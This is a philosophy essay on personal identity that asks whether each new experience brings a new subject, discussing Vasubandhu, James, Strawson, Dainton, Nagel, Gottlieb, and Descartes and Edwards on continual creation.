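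Vasubandhu uses the same mechanism to explain other kinds of continuity, including habits and the effects of past deeds. A thought that someone has had often or recently comes back more easily, because its seeds are more numerous or fresher. He also uses this account to argue against a self that controls the mind. If such a self existed, he argues, thoughts would not arise in such disorder, and we could concentrate for as long as we liked.

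The Nyāya philosophers pointed out that one person does not remember what another has experienced. Vasubandhu can explain this without a self. When I see something, the experience leaves a seed in my continuum but not in yours, so a memory of it can arise only in mine.

But an experience in one continuum can cause a mental event in another. In Das's example, Yajñadatta tells Devadatta about blowing out the candles on his fifth birthday, and Devadatta later seems to remember blowing out candles on his own fifth birthday. Yajñadatta's experience caused this apparent memory and resembles it, but Devadatta is not remembering anything. Hanner reports that Kapstein makes the same point with Pythagoras, whose discovery of his theorem is a cause of countless students knowing it. Kapstein thinks that Vasubandhu has to add that the original experience and the memory occur in the same continuum, and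 that this addition reintroduces personal identity.

It does so only if "the same continuum" means "the same person". Vasubandhu could say instead that the causal route from an experience to a memory matters. Yajñadatta's experience reached Devadatta through speech and hearing, whereas a real memory comes from a series of mental events, each directly producing the next. Vasubandhu doesn't explain what makes a route the right one. A physicalist could say that the right route stays inside one brain, but Vasubandhu could not, because he thought that the continuum continues after the brain dies.

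His opponents also ask *whose* memory it is. Vasubandhu asks them what it means to own something, and they answer that a man named Caitra owns a cow because he can use it as he likes. Hanner (2018), in *Moral Agency and the Paradox of Self-Interested Concern for the Future*, explains that Vasubandhu uses this answer to support his own view. If ownership is control, the owner of a memory is whatever causes it, which is an earlier mental event. "Caitra remembers" means that a memory has arisen from a perception in the continuum that people call "Caitra".

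### What "I" stands for

Vasubandhu thinks that "I" refers to the continuum. Saying "I am in pain" is like saying "The forest has borne fruit", which is true because one or more of the trees has. We go wrong only when we think of the forest as something beyond the trees. In another of his comparisons, a line of ants looks like a brown stripe.

One of his arguments is that people say things like "I am fair" and "I am thin". An eternal soul isn't thin, so "I" must refer to something that includes the body. Opponents replied that this is a figure of speech, as when a master says of a trusted servant, "He is me". Das adds a modern example, "I am parked out the back", where the speaker means that his car is parked there.

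Das finds a better defence in Vasubandhu's general view of how words refer. On this view, a word refers to whatever normally prompts competent speakers to use it. We say "milk" because of a certain look, taste and feel, so "milk" refers to those qualities together. We say "I" because we are aware of a certain body or of certain thoughts and feelings, so "I" refers to them, even if we wrongly believe that they belong to a lasting owner.

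This makes it hard to classify Vasubandhu under the new-subject claim. In everyday terms, "I" refers to a series that lasts for a lifetime and beyond, so it is false that I began a moment ago. But he thinks that, strictly speaking, there is no subject at all. In each moment there is an awareness in which someone seems to be aware of something, but there is no one separate from that awareness. One could call each awareness a very brief subject, but Vasubandhu does not.

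Vasubandhu has more difficulty explaining concern for the future. People carry umbrellas and save money because they think "I would be happy later", and his opponents asked how this makes sense without a lasting self. He replies that the concern is for later events in the same continuum. He adds that this self-love depends on mistaking the continuum for a single thing, and that people who overcome the mistake can care for others instead. Surveys, however, have not found that Buddhist monks fear death less than other people do. Hanner thinks Vasubandhu's reply leaves a tension, because he wants to keep our ordinary ways of talking about ourselves, and here the ordinary way of talking depends on the belief he rejects.

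### Touching what one has seen

Another Nyāya argument starts from recognition. A man sees a jar in the evening and later, in the dark, puts his hand on it and thinks, "I am touching the thing I saw." Neither his eyes nor his hand can both see and feel the jar. Vātsyāyana, who wrote an early commentary on the school's basic text, argued that there must be a single knower who saw the jar and now touches it. If the seeing and the touching were only two separate events, nobody could compare them, just as nobody can compare what he touches with what another man saw.

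Vasubandhu says briefly that recognition comes from memory. On his account, seeing a jar leaves a seed, and the later touch of the jar occurs in the continuum that carries this seed. The seed produces a memory of how the jar looked, and one awareness then takes in both the remembered look and the feel of the jar.

This seems to be enough. Whatever makes the comparison needs both pieces of information at the time, but it need not have existed when the first was gathered. A doctor can compare today's X-ray with one that a colleague took ten years ago. The Nyāya philosophers would reply that the doctor doesn't think "I took that one", while the man in the dark does think "I saw this". But if the memory comes from the earlier event in first-person form, he would think this whether or not anyone had lasted from one event to the other, so his confidence can't settle whether anyone did.

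The argument does show that a single awareness must include both the feel and the look when they are compared. If one event contained only the feel and the next only the look, there would be no recognition, however close together the events were.

### The Personalists

Some Buddhists also thought that a series of events was not enough to make a person. The Vātsīputrīyas, whom modern scholars often call the Personalists, held that a person is real and is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. They thought that the person depends on the aggregates, but that nobody can say exactly how the two are related. Das compares this to the modern idea of emergence, in which things arranged in the right way give rise to something with new powers of its own.

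The Personalists' formula resembles Nāgasena's "neither the same nor another", but they were comparing a person with the aggregates on which that person depends, while Nāgasena was comparing one stage of a life with another.

Vasubandhu asks what the Personalists mean when they say that a person "depends on" the aggregates. If they mean that we form the idea of a person when we notice the aggregates, then "person" refers only to the aggregates, as "milk" refers only to a certain look, taste and feel. If they mean that the aggregates cause the person, then the person must change whenever the aggregates do, so it can't be what stays the same. The Personalists wouldn't accept a person with no cause either, because that would be the eternal self that Buddhists reject. Vasubandhu also objects that if we perceive persons in a way nobody can describe, we can't be sure what we are perceiving at any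 other time.

The argument about causes counts against anyone who believes in an unchanging person. But a Personalist could agree that the person changes along with the aggregates and still hold that the same person lasts through the changes. Vasubandhu can answer this only with his claim that nothing survives a change.

### Rebirth and the body

These philosophers were not physicalists. They counted the body as one of five aggregates, and the Abhidharma scholars described matter largely by how it appears in experience, as colour, heat or solidity. The Cārvākas, who were materialists in ancient India, held that the self is the living body and ends at death. Buddhists rejected this as one of two extreme views, the other being that the self is eternal.

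They did not accept the dependence claim either, since they thought experience could go on without any physical activity to support it. Vasubandhu discusses realms in which beings have minds but no bodies. He also reports the orthodox belief that consciousness keeps the body alive, even in deep sleep, whereas a physicalist would say that the body sustains consciousness.

Most Buddhists thought that a person's last moment of consciousness causes the first moment of the next life. Harris (2018), in *Promising Across Lives to Save Non-Existent Beings*, asks whether this is enough to make the two lives one person's. The next life has a different body, and all but a few spiritually advanced people lose every memory, belief and conscious intention. The causal link by itself proves little, since an oak that grows out of a man's grave is also causally linked to him but is not the same person.

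However, Buddhists believed that deep habits of feeling and response pass from one life to the next. Harris thinks that, because of these habits, we can reasonably say the two lives belong to either one person or two closely related people.

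## Does each new experience bring a new subject?

Vasubandhu thought that, strictly speaking, a series of mental events has no subject, whereas the American psychologist and philosopher William James thought it has many, one after another. He presented this view in the chapter on the self in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he tried to explain why people feel they are the same person from day to day without assuming they have souls.

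### James's herd of cattle

James imagines Peter and Paul waking up in the same bed. Peter can recall what each of them had in mind the night before, but he never takes Paul's thoughts for his own, because, James says, his memories of his own thoughts have a "warmth and intimacy" that his idea of Paul's thoughts lacks. James traces this warmth to Peter's constant feeling of his own body, or perhaps to a feeling of thinking itself. Stories that our parents tell about our infancy usually lack it. We learn what the child said and did but not what the child felt, so the child seems as foreign to us as a stranger's child.

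A person's past is therefore like a herd of cattle that has roamed the prairie all winter. In spring the owner picks out the animals with his brand, which corresponds to warmth in the comparison. James then objects to his own comparison that the cattle have the brand because they already belonged to the owner, so the brand can't be what makes them his. On the common-sense view, there must therefore be a real owner, such as a soul, who was there all along.

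James replies that the owner is the present thought. By a "thought" he means any state of mind, including sensations and feelings. Each thought knows the one before it, finds it warm, and takes it over, along with everything the earlier thought had taken over. A common-sense objection is that my past was always mine, whereas on this account the present thought seems to round up wild cattle that nobody owned. James answers that ownership can pass by inheritance. If each owner leaves the herd to the next at the moment of death, the cattle always have an owner, though no owner lasts long. "Each Thought is thus born an owner, and dies owned," he writes. He borrows Kant's example of a series of elastic balls, in which each ball strikes the next and passes on both its motion and its awareness of that motion, until the last ball is aware of everything the others went through.

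James concludes that the passing thought is itself the thinker. He admits that the act of taking over a thought is obscure. A thought cannot take itself over, so it belongs to nobody until the next thought takes it over, and the last thought of a person's life presumably never belongs to anyone.

James accepts the new-subject claim, but he doesn't think experience feels like a series of separate pieces. He compares consciousness to a stream because it seems to flow without breaks.

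James's account has two difficulties. First, a thought can claim a past that isn't its own. Devadatta seemed to remember blowing out candles on his fifth birthday, but the birthday was really Yajñadatta's, and Devadatta's apparent memory might be as warm as any other. James could say that the warmth has to come from an earlier thought that had it, but then the route from one thought to the next determines whose past it is, not the present thought's claim to own it. Second, the herd always has an owner only if each owner is born exactly when the last one dies, and during dreamless sleep there is no thought to inherit it.

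James didn't base any of this on physicalism. He thought that thoughts accompany brain states according to a law nobody could yet explain, and said that if he had to speculate, he would find a single world-soul more promising than many separate souls. He objected that the individual soul explains nothing. He argued that we can observe only the stream of thoughts, and that a soul that lasted forever would comfort no one unless the stream continued too.

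### Thick, traditional and thin subjects

Strawson agrees with James about the thinker, and he is a materialist. Strawson, in *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, an unfinished draft, separates three things that people mean by a subject:

- A *thick* subject is a whole human being or other animal.
- A *traditional* subject is something inside the human being that has the experiences and lasts, often called "the self".
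- A *thin* subject exists only while there is an experience of which it is the subject.

Most people assume that thick and traditional subjects both continue to exist during dreamless sleep. A thin subject can't, because there is no experience for it to have. But a thin subject can last a long time. Strawson points out that Descartes's soul, which is always conscious and possibly immortal, is a thin subject. Human thin subjects are brief only if human experience comes in brief stretches, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether it does.

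According to Strawson, a thin subject is part of a human being in the same straightforward way as a toe or a temporary spot on the skin. It is made of brain activity, and he compares it to a string of party lights while they are flashing, each in a pattern that depends on the others. We can store the lights in a box until next year, but we can't store the lights-while-flashing.

Strawson thinks we already use "I" for both the human being and the inner subject. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Strawson's book *Selves* (2009) in the London Review of Books, agrees that there are two uses. In "I'll meet you in front of Carnegie Hall", the word refers to a human being whom other people can see. In "I hear an oboe", it refers to whatever is conscious of the oboe. Shoemaker, in a review of *Selves*, finds it incoherent to say, as Strawson does, that we are thick subjects in one respect and thin subjects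 in another. He argues that "we" has to mean the same thing throughout that sentence, and one thing can't be two different things.

### Strawson's argument for short-lived selves

Strawson develops his argument over several works. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Every experience is an experience *for* someone or something, so every experience has a subject.
2. So whenever there is an experience, there is a thin subject, which lasts only as long as the experience does.
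3. Human experience comes in short stretches, each of them a separate experience.
4. So each human being has a great many thin subjects, one after another.
5. A self is a subject of experience that is a single thing because of its mental nature.
6. Thin subjects pass this test at least as well as anything else does.
7. Experiences are activity in the brain, so thin subjects are physical things.
8. So each human being has a great many short-lived selves, and each of them is a physical thing.

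Only the seventh step uses materialism. Someone who believed that experiences happen in a soul could accept the first six steps and conclude that there are many short-lived selves that aren't physical.

Strawson thinks nobody can sensibly deny the first step. If there could be intense pain with nobody feeling it, he says, there would be no point in stopping it. He doesn't mind if Buddhists and others prefer to speak of "subjectivity" rather than "a subject", as long as they accept that experience is always for someone or something.

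Shoemaker objects to the second step. A man can't be a husband without a wife, but if his wife dies, the man who was a husband still exists. Perhaps "thin subject" is a term like "husband", and describes a person only while he is having experiences. If so, the first step gives us no reason to think that anything goes out of existence when an experience ends. Strawson himself mentions a similar objection from the philosopher John Broome, about a "thin eater" who exists only while eating, since it would be silly to say that such a being dies at the end of every meal.

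Strawson concedes that his definition doesn't show that thin subjects are important. In the chapters of *Selves* headed *Metaphysics*, he also says that whether to call something a subject when it isn't having any experience is a "terminological decision." He decides against it and tells his opponent, "You simply choose to put things differently." Yet he also says that, as a matter of fundamental metaphysics, subjects of experience are really just thin subjects. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the difference is only a choice of words, then someone who says that the same subject slept and woke up has made no mistake.

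### Does consciousness keep restarting?

At first, Strawson's evidence for the third step was introspection. In his 1996 essay in the London Review of Books, he says that when he sits alone and watches his thinking, he finds himself repeatedly returning to consciousness from a moment of complete unconsciousness. "It is as if consciousness is continually restarting," he writes. He thinks most people miss the gaps, just as they miss their blinks. Listening to music can make experience seem more continuous, but he thinks it may still cut out and restart.

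Looking for the gaps might create them. Strawson replies that we sometimes notice a gap only after it has happened, when we weren't looking. But he admits that the question is in a sense undecidable, because to settle it we would have to observe our experience while nobody was observing it. *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* objects instead that what Strawson describes as moments of unconsciousness are really conscious states with a character of their own. This seems a serious problem, since it is hard to see how a moment of complete unconsciousness could seem like anything. A person could at most notice that something had changed.

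Strawson's estimate of how long the unbroken stretches last has varied. In 1996 he said they last between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. In the draft he bets on a maximum of about three seconds, with many being much shorter. In *Selves*, according to Nagel, he sees no reason to think that any self outlasts the "lived present", which lasts less than a second. Even if every stretch lasted three seconds, someone awake for sixteen hours would have at least 19,000 subjects that day, provided the stretches followed each other closely.

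The argument doesn't depend on gaps, though. Strawson says that one experience might follow another immediately, or even begin before the first has fully faded, and there would still be two experiences and so two subjects. If they overlapped, neither subject would notice the other. In *Selves* he imagines an experience whose content changes completely after ten milliseconds, without any gap. He thinks this is unlikely, but says that if it happened, the first subject would end there and a new one would begin.

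He says this because he suspects that an experience, its subject and its content are all the same thing. Neither the subject nor the content can exist without the other, and he thinks that only identity could explain why. He knows this sounds odd, since subjects feel things and contents don't. An opponent could say instead that the content is a feature of the subject, as a smile is a feature of a face, and that the same subject can have different contents at different times. Strawson replies that there is no real distinction between a thing and its features. That is a claim about everything that exists, and anyone who doubts it has no reason to think that a change of content brings a new subject.

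If one experience can follow another without a gap, however, we need a way to tell where one ends and the next begins. Otherwise a whole day of waking life could be one experience with one subject. Strawson suspects that each experience is a separate surge of activity in the brain, but he calls this an empirical matter.

### What makes something a single thing

Strawson reaches the fifth step by asking what people think a self is and then removing whatever isn't essential. Most people think of their self as a single mental thing that has experiences, lasts for years, acts, has a personality, and is distinct from the whole human being. He argues that personality isn't essential, because a person who is exhausted, or has just had a hot bath, may feel for a while like nothing more than a point of view. He thinks that lasting for years isn't essential either, partly because he has no feeling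 that he himself, as opposed to the human being Galen Strawson, will be there in the future. The essential features are being a subject, being mental, and being a single thing.

Strawson requires a subject to be single in the way a marble is, which is a stronger sense than the one in which a pile of marbles is single. A person may be listening to Schubert, watching the sunset, drinking wine and trying to remember where the car keys are, all at once. These are parts of one experience, because one subject is aware of them all. We can divide a pile of marbles into two smaller piles, but Strawson thinks we can't divide this experience into parts that are each a complete experience with its own subject. He concludes that nothing has a better claim to be a single thing than a thin subject, however briefly it exists. He points out that physicists accept particles that last far less time.

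Shoemaker doubts that this test picks out thin subjects. Strawson no longer requires a self to be distinct from the human being, so an ordinary person could pass it. A person is a subject of experience, and if memories and intentions are what make someone the same person over the years, a person also has a kind of mental unity. We would then not need to look for anything shorter-lived inside the person.

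Some writers call momentary-self views *empty individualism*, a name that comes from the philosopher Daniel Kolak's *I Am You* (2004). Kolak contrasted it with *closed individualism*, the ordinary belief that each of us is one separate person throughout life, and with his own *open individualism*, the view that there is only one subject, who is everybody. The name doesn't suit Strawson very well, since he believes in far more selves than most people do.

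### Why not say that the self is the brain?

The obvious view for a materialist who wants a lasting self is that the self is the brain, or the part of the brain that produces consciousness. Strawson calls this the *brain-system view*. He says it is perfectly reasonable and that he doesn't expect to argue anyone out of it.

Strawson's main objection is that a brain system isn't enough of a single thing. He thinks a self's unity has to come from its *mental* nature, and a brain in dreamless sleep has no experience to unify it. The cells that produce consciousness may be the same at midnight as they were at noon, but being one collection of cells doesn't make them one subject. A brain system would also normally include the walls of its cells and the fatty insulation around its nerve fibres, whereas Strawson counts only the activity that directly makes up the experience as part of the subject.

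This standard is too strict for most of the things we care about. A heart does nothing between beats, but we still think that one heart beats for eighty years, because it is an organ with a lasting structure and a job to do. It is not obvious why a subject couldn't last in the same way. Strawson could reply that this explains what makes something one organ, while he is asking what makes something one subject. But someone who thinks the subject is the brain can answer that an organ is a subject if its job is to have experiences.

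Nagel defended something like the brain-system view in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People talked about gold long before they knew about atoms, but the word already referred to a substance with a certain atomic structure. Nagel thought that "I" works similarly. It refers to whatever underlies my mental life and makes its continuity possible, and if that turns out to be my brain, then I could lose everything except my functioning brain and still exist. On this view, there could be a lasting self even though Hume didn't find one when he looked inward, just as gold has an atomic structure that nobody can see by looking at a ring. The copy on Mars would not be the traveller, because it would have a new brain.

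Nagel was more doubtful in his 2009 review. He still believed that the subject of his present experience had existed for a long time, or at least that this made sense. But he wrote that it isn't clear that the brain's physical existence is enough to keep a subject in existence, and that a soul may be no better. He said he had no other theory. He also suggested that Strawson's view is really that there are no selves, only human beings who have one experience after another.

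### Dainton's stream of consciousness

The British philosopher Barry Dainton accepts that a subject is essentially something conscious, but he thinks it can last. In the five-note tune, the listener hears the first note give way to the second, and the second give way to the third. Dainton thinks such neighbouring stretches of experience are directly experienced together, a relation he calls *phenomenal continuity*. The listener doesn't experience the first and fifth notes together, but a chain of overlapping links connects them, so one subject hears the whole tune. The structure resembles Parfit's psychological continuity, except that the links are felt transitions rather than memories or intentions.

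Psychological continuity and the continuity of a stream of consciousness normally go together. To separate them, Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, imagine one machine that can divert a stream of consciousness from one brain to another, and a second that can transfer memories, beliefs and character. If both machines swap you with Smith, they think that you end up in Smith's brain. If only the second machine is used, your stream continues in your original brain, and they think that you stay there too, with Smith's memories. On this view, you go where your stream of consciousness goes. Dainton, in *The Phenomenal Self*, argues that we can easily imagine surviving enormous psychological changes as long as our stream of consciousness continues.

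Dainton's view directly challenges Strawson, who thinks that a new subject can replace an old one without any felt break. Strawson can explain why a listener feels no break between notes, because short-term memory carries the previous moment into the new one, and moods and bodily sensations change slowly. But Dainton holds that the flow from one note to the next is part of the experience itself, and that remembering the first note while hearing the second would not be enough to produce it.

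If Dainton is right that neighbouring experiences are directly experienced together, the subject of the first must also be the subject of the second, because nobody can experience two things together without experiencing both. Strawson would have to say that neighbouring experiences only seem to be experienced together. Two surges of brain activity could overlap in time without anyone experiencing them together, so this overlap wouldn't settle whether Dainton or Strawson is right.

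Dainton's main problem is that streams of consciousness stop, so he says that a subject is a set of *capacities* for experience, such as the capacities to hear, see and feel pain. Capacities belong to one subject if they can contribute to a single stream. They remain while a person sleeps, and if they had been active all night, they would have produced one unbroken stream from evening to morning. In *The Sense of Self*, Dainton (2016) adds that since a subject consists only of these capacities, having an experience means producing it.

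A critic of *The Phenomenal Self* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the capacity version abandons the idea that made the theory attractive. It is intuitive that a person goes where a stream of consciousness goes, but nobody feels a capacity. The critic adds that many people have the same range of possible experiences, so we can't use that range to identify which person waking this morning fell asleep in a given bed. Dainton has an answer to the second objection: even if two sleepers have exactly similar capacities, there would have been two streams had both stayed awake. The first objection is harder to answer, because the capacity version relies on a judgement about streams in cases where there is no stream.

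### A night's sleep

Nagel asks what could make the subject who hears the alarm the same one who saw the late news. Suppose a woman watches the news at eleven, sleeps dreamlessly, dreams at three, sleeps dreamlessly again, and wakes to the alarm at seven.

On Strawson's view, sleep is nothing special. The subject who saw the first headline had gone before the weather forecast, and thousands more came and went before the woman fell asleep. While she sleeps dreamlessly, there is a human being in the bed but no thin subject. The dream has its own short-lived subjects, and a new one hears the alarm. The human being lasts all night and still knows French in the morning, because her brain stores what she knows. Strawson is uncertain whether a thin subject knows French. In the draft he says that it does, as much as anybody can at a given moment. In *Selves* he is willing to say that thin subjects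 are "creatures of the surface" that lack such lasting abilities.

On Dainton's stream version, before he brings in capacities, one subject lasts from when the woman wakes up until her last waking experience, provided that nothing interrupts the stream. A second subject has the dream, and a third hears the alarm. But if the alarm wakes her in the middle of the dream, and the dream flows into waking, the subject who was dreaming hears it. It seems strange that the timing of an alarm should determine which subject gets up. A deep enough afternoon nap would also end a subject's existence.

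A defender of the stream version could deny that the stream stops. Strawson himself says it is an unsettled empirical question whether ordinary people are ever completely without experience, even in sleep. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended another possibility, that the last experience before sleep joins directly onto the first one afterwards. But most people notice no such join when they wake up, and it would be difficult to tell a real one from a memory of the night before.

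On the capacity version, one subject sees the news, has the dream and hears the alarm. The brain view implies the same, for the simpler reason that the same brain is in the bed all night. The two views differ only if the brain changes in unusual ways. Dainton thinks a person could survive having her brain turned into silicates, as long as her capacities for experience remained the same. Someone who thinks the self is a living organ would have to say that she no longer existed and something else had her experiences.

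On all four views, the woman would feel the same in the morning. She would remember the news and feel sure that she had watched it, so her confidence is not evidence for any of the views.

### General anaesthesia

The next day the woman has an operation under a general anaesthetic. Strawson again doesn't treat this as a special case, since the subject who starts counting backwards from ten may not last until nine even without the drug. On the stream version, the subject who goes under never wakes up, unless some trace of experience continues throughout the operation.

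Anaesthesia is a harder case for the capacity version than sleep. A loud noise will wake a sleeper, so it is easy to say that she could have had experiences at any time, but a surgeon's knife will not wake a properly anaesthetised patient. Dainton can say that the drug blocks the patient's capacities without removing them, as locking a piano's lid stops anyone from playing it but leaves the strings in place.

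In some comas, injury has damaged the parts of the brain that produce consciousness, so that for a time no stimulus could bring it back. Dainton and Bayne suggest that a subject can survive this if the brain would regain the capacity for consciousness on its own. But suppose that one patient's brain repairs itself and another's needs a surgeon to make the same small repair. It is hard to believe that only the first patient survives when both brains end up in the same condition. Dainton has also considered a looser rule, under which a subject survives if minor changes would be enough to restore the damaged capacities. He then has to say how minor, and there seems to be no natural place to draw the line.

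The brain view easily accounts for survival through anaesthesia and coma, since the brain is there throughout. It has a problem with a brain that stays alive but permanently loses the ability to produce experience, because it implies that the self still exists even though it will never be conscious again. Nagel avoided this result by requiring a *functioning* brain. But then we have to decide whether an anaesthetised or injured brain counts as functioning, which is the same problem that Dainton has with capacities.

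### One subject, two persons

Even if one subject lasts all night, the woman who wakes up may not be the same person in the sense that matters for blame and planning ahead. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, assumes for the sake of argument that we are subjects who last through phenomenal continuity. He adds a requirement only for being the same *person*, which he argues depends on memories, beliefs and intentions that link one time to another.

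In one of Gottlieb's cases, a man called John dies and his stream of consciousness continues in an afterlife, where he has sensations but can't notice, remember, want or believe anything. Gottlieb compares this to hearing a drill in the street during an absorbing conversation and not noticing it until noon. We did hear it before noon, he thinks, but the sound had no effect on anything else in our minds. All of John's experiences in the afterlife are like that. He could eat lobster and be unable to say whether he was tasting it. Gottlieb concludes that John, while alive, has no good reason to look forward to the afterlife or to dread it, although he will be there.

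The obvious objection is that John has every reason to dread the afterlife if he will be in agony there. Gottlieb replies that a pain is distinct from its hurting, and that it may hurt only because we want it to stop. John can't want anything, so his pains might not hurt. This reply depends on a disputed theory of pain, since many people think that hurting is part of how a pain feels, whatever else is going on in the mind. If they are right, John should care what happens to him in the afterlife, and phenomenal continuity is enough to justify at least some concern for the future.

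Gottlieb's other case is about blame. John murders a man he hates, and just afterwards a machine replaces his memories and personality without interrupting his stream of consciousness. He is now a gentle man who can't imagine killing anyone. Gottlieb thinks this man is the same subject as the murderer but a different person, and that we shouldn't blame him for the murder, even if John arranged the procedure himself. That is hard to accept, because it would let a murderer escape blame by planning to forget. But we could at least blame John for arranging the procedure if some of his old self remained.

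Gottlieb also holds that beings like us cannot be the same person over time without being the same subject. If Strawson were right about how long subjects last, nobody would then be to blame for anything that happened more than a few seconds ago. Strawson allows that human beings last, so he can reply that we blame the human being. But he then needs the thick subject for promises, punishment and pensions, and the thin subject only to describe what experience is.

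## Does physicalism imply that the subject is replaced?

Strawson is a materialist who thinks that each experience has its own subject, and it would be natural to suppose that the first belief led him to the second. Many people who have never read him make a similar move from what the brain does to what happens to the self. In steps, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A brain's activity at around a given time fixes what experience the person has then.
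2. The brain's activity at the next moment is numerically different activity.
3. So the experience at the next moment is a numerically different experience.
4. A subject is nothing beyond its experience.
5. So the subject at the next moment is a different subject.

### Where the new subject comes from

Nearly every physicalist would accept the opening premise, which is a strong form of the dependence claim. But supervenience, the loosest physicalist thesis, implies only that two brains doing exactly the same thing would have exactly similar experiences. It doesn't determine how to count those experiences. Similarly, the motion of the water molecules in a bath at any moment fixes the bath's temperature at that moment. The molecules are moving differently a moment later, but if the bath stays at 40 degrees, we don't say that it has had a long series of temperatures. To infer a different experience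 from different brain activity, we need the stronger thesis that each particular experience *is* a particular stretch of brain activity. Many physicalists accept that too.

The second premise is true if it means that a brain's activity in one second is distinct from its activity in the next. But distinct stretches of activity can belong to a single process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* gives the example of a football match, whose two halves are different events but parts of one match. So the third line could mean that the person has had two experiences or two parts of one experience. Suppose there are two experiences.

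One subject can have two experiences, so a new experience doesn't by itself imply a new subject. That conclusion depends on the premise that a subject is nothing beyond its experience, and the premise's defenders don't derive it from physicalism. Hume found only perceptions when he looked inward, James thought that a soul would explain nothing, and Strawson argues that a subject and its experience can't exist apart. Hume's version doesn't lead to the conclusion anyway, because he takes the subject to be a bundle of perceptions, and a bundle can contain perceptions from many years.

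Someone who thinks that the mind isn't physical can also accept the premise that a subject is nothing beyond its experience. In the chapters of *Selves* headed *Metaphysics*, Strawson argues that Descartes did. On his reading, Descartes thought that a mind consists entirely of conscious thinking, with no underlying soul-stuff that does the thinking, and that it lasts because its thinking never stops. So even if the premise is true, a new subject replaces the old one only if the experiences at different moments are separate, rather than parts of one long experience.

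If anything, physicalism makes the premise less attractive. A woman absorbed in a concert can still do long division and intends to visit her sister on Sunday. If her mind consists only of her present experience, it is hard to see where that ability and intention could be. Strawson is willing to say that thin subjects lack such lasting abilities, but he points out that most materialists don't have this problem, because they think the mind is the brain, and a brain has many features besides its experiences.

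Physicalists believe that everything is physical, but it doesn't follow that everything is an activity. A brain is as physical as its activity, and so is the animal whose brain it is. So it would be a mistake to defend the argument by saying that, if physicalism is true, there is nothing in the head except brain activity, and the subject must be some of that activity.

### The same argument about a stone

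Suppose a stone is lying on a beach. The arrangement and motion of its atoms at any moment fix its state at that moment, including how warm it is. Its atoms never stop vibrating, and their vibrations in the next second are numerically different events, so the stone will then be in a numerically different state. If we also assume that a stone is nothing beyond its present state, there will then be a different stone.

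Most people would reject the added premise. A stone has states but is not itself a state, and the same stone can be warm at noon and cold at midnight. Stones are physical, so if being physical were enough to make a thing last only a moment, stones would last only a moment too.

A defender of the argument can either accept the conclusion about the stone or try to show that we are different from stones. Accepting it is less absurd than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004) describes a common belief that we set the standards for how many repairs a bicycle can have and still be the same bicycle. Perhaps a stone's identity is also a convention, and we count one stone over a thousand years only because it suits us. The same might then be true of people. But in that case, someone who says there has been a new stone every second is only counting in an unusual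 way, and hasn't discovered a fact that the rest of us missed. This reply could at most establish the no-further-fact claim, which doesn't favour "a new subject" over "the same subject".

The better reply is that a stone exists whether or not much is happening to it, but an experience exists only while it is happening, like a flash of lightning. And if a dentist is going to pull out my tooth tomorrow, whether the pain will be mine doesn't seem to depend on a convention about how to count.

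This is a fair description of experiences, and many physicalists would agree with it. But it applies to subjects only if they are happenings too, and a brain or an animal is much more like a stone than like a flash of lightning. The defender may have some other reason to think subjects are happenings, as Strawson does. Any such reason would be about what subjects are, and someone who thinks the mind isn't physical could accept it just as easily. The defender can't combine the two replies, since one treats our lasting as a convention like a stone's and the other denies this.

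### Continual re-creation in Descartes and Edwards

The idea that something remakes us from moment to moment is much older than brain science, and in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries people usually thought that something was God. In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes asks what keeps him in existence. He reasons that his life divides into countless parts, none of which depends on the others, so his having existed a moment ago doesn't guarantee that he exists now. Some cause must, as it were, create him again. He argues that keeping a thing in existence takes the same power as creating it, so preserving and creating differ only in how we think of them. If he had this power himself, he would be conscious of it, since he is a thinking thing. He isn't, so he concludes that he depends on something else, which he eventually identifies as God.

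This argument doesn't involve matter, and at that point in the *Meditations* Descartes still doubts whether bodies exist. He also doesn't think that God keeps replacing him with someone else. In his synopsis of the book, included in the seminar readings *Life and Consciousness*, he says that all of a mind's thoughts can change without its becoming a different mind. If preserving him and creating him are the same act, calling it creation doesn't imply that the result is someone new.

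LoLordo (2017) writes in *Jonathan Edwards's Monism* that the doctrine of continual creation was very widely accepted, but that as far as she knows, Edwards was the first to argue that nothing endures through time.

Edwards, a New England theologian, defended the doctrine that all human beings share the guilt of Adam's sin. An obvious objection is that we are not Adam, and not even God can make us one with him. In *The Imputation of Adam's Sin stated*, a chapter of *Original Sin*, Edwards (1758) answered that nothing in the created world is the same thing from one moment to the next except by God's decree.

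He takes the moon as an example. The moon's existence now must have a cause, which is either its existence a moment ago or the power of God. It can't be the moon's past existence, because the past moment is over and nothing can act at a time when it doesn't exist. That moment was recent, but it is as completely gone as one from twenty years ago. So God must be producing the moon now, as much from nothing as when he first created it, and what he produces is a new effect that resembles the old one.

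Edwards compares this with an image in a mirror, which seems to stay there but is really a series of new images produced by new rays of light. If something comes between the object and the mirror, the image vanishes at once, so its past existence did nothing to keep it there. Edwards thinks that everything in the created world is like this, including thought and consciousness. In his view, God gives the successive effects similar properties and treats them as one, which leads us to do the same. That is why a hundred-year-old tree is the same plant as the sprout it grew from. Edwards sees no reason why God could not treat Adam and his descendants as one too.

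Edwards once argued that having someone's memories is not enough to be that person. In an early note, reprinted in *Jonathan Edwards on Personal Identity*, he pointed out that God could annihilate him and then create another being with the same ideas. He later held that something very like this happens to everyone at every moment, and that the result is the same person only because God counts it as the same.

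### How one physical state leads to the next

In a physical process, an earlier state causes a later one, so a physicalist doesn't need anything outside the process to keep creating it. A candle flame melts the wax just below it, and the melted wax feeds the flame a moment later. A mirror image doesn't help cause its own later states, so it vanishes when the light stops. A brain is more like the flame because each burst of activity helps to cause the next, even though the brain needs a constant supply of oxygen and light and sound keep altering what it does.

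The mirror comparison has another weakness. The image may be new at every moment, but that is no reason to think the mirror is. A physicalist could say that experiences are like the images and the brain is like the mirror. Edwards thought the mirror is also new at every moment, but to show this he needs his principle that nothing can act at a time when it doesn't exist.

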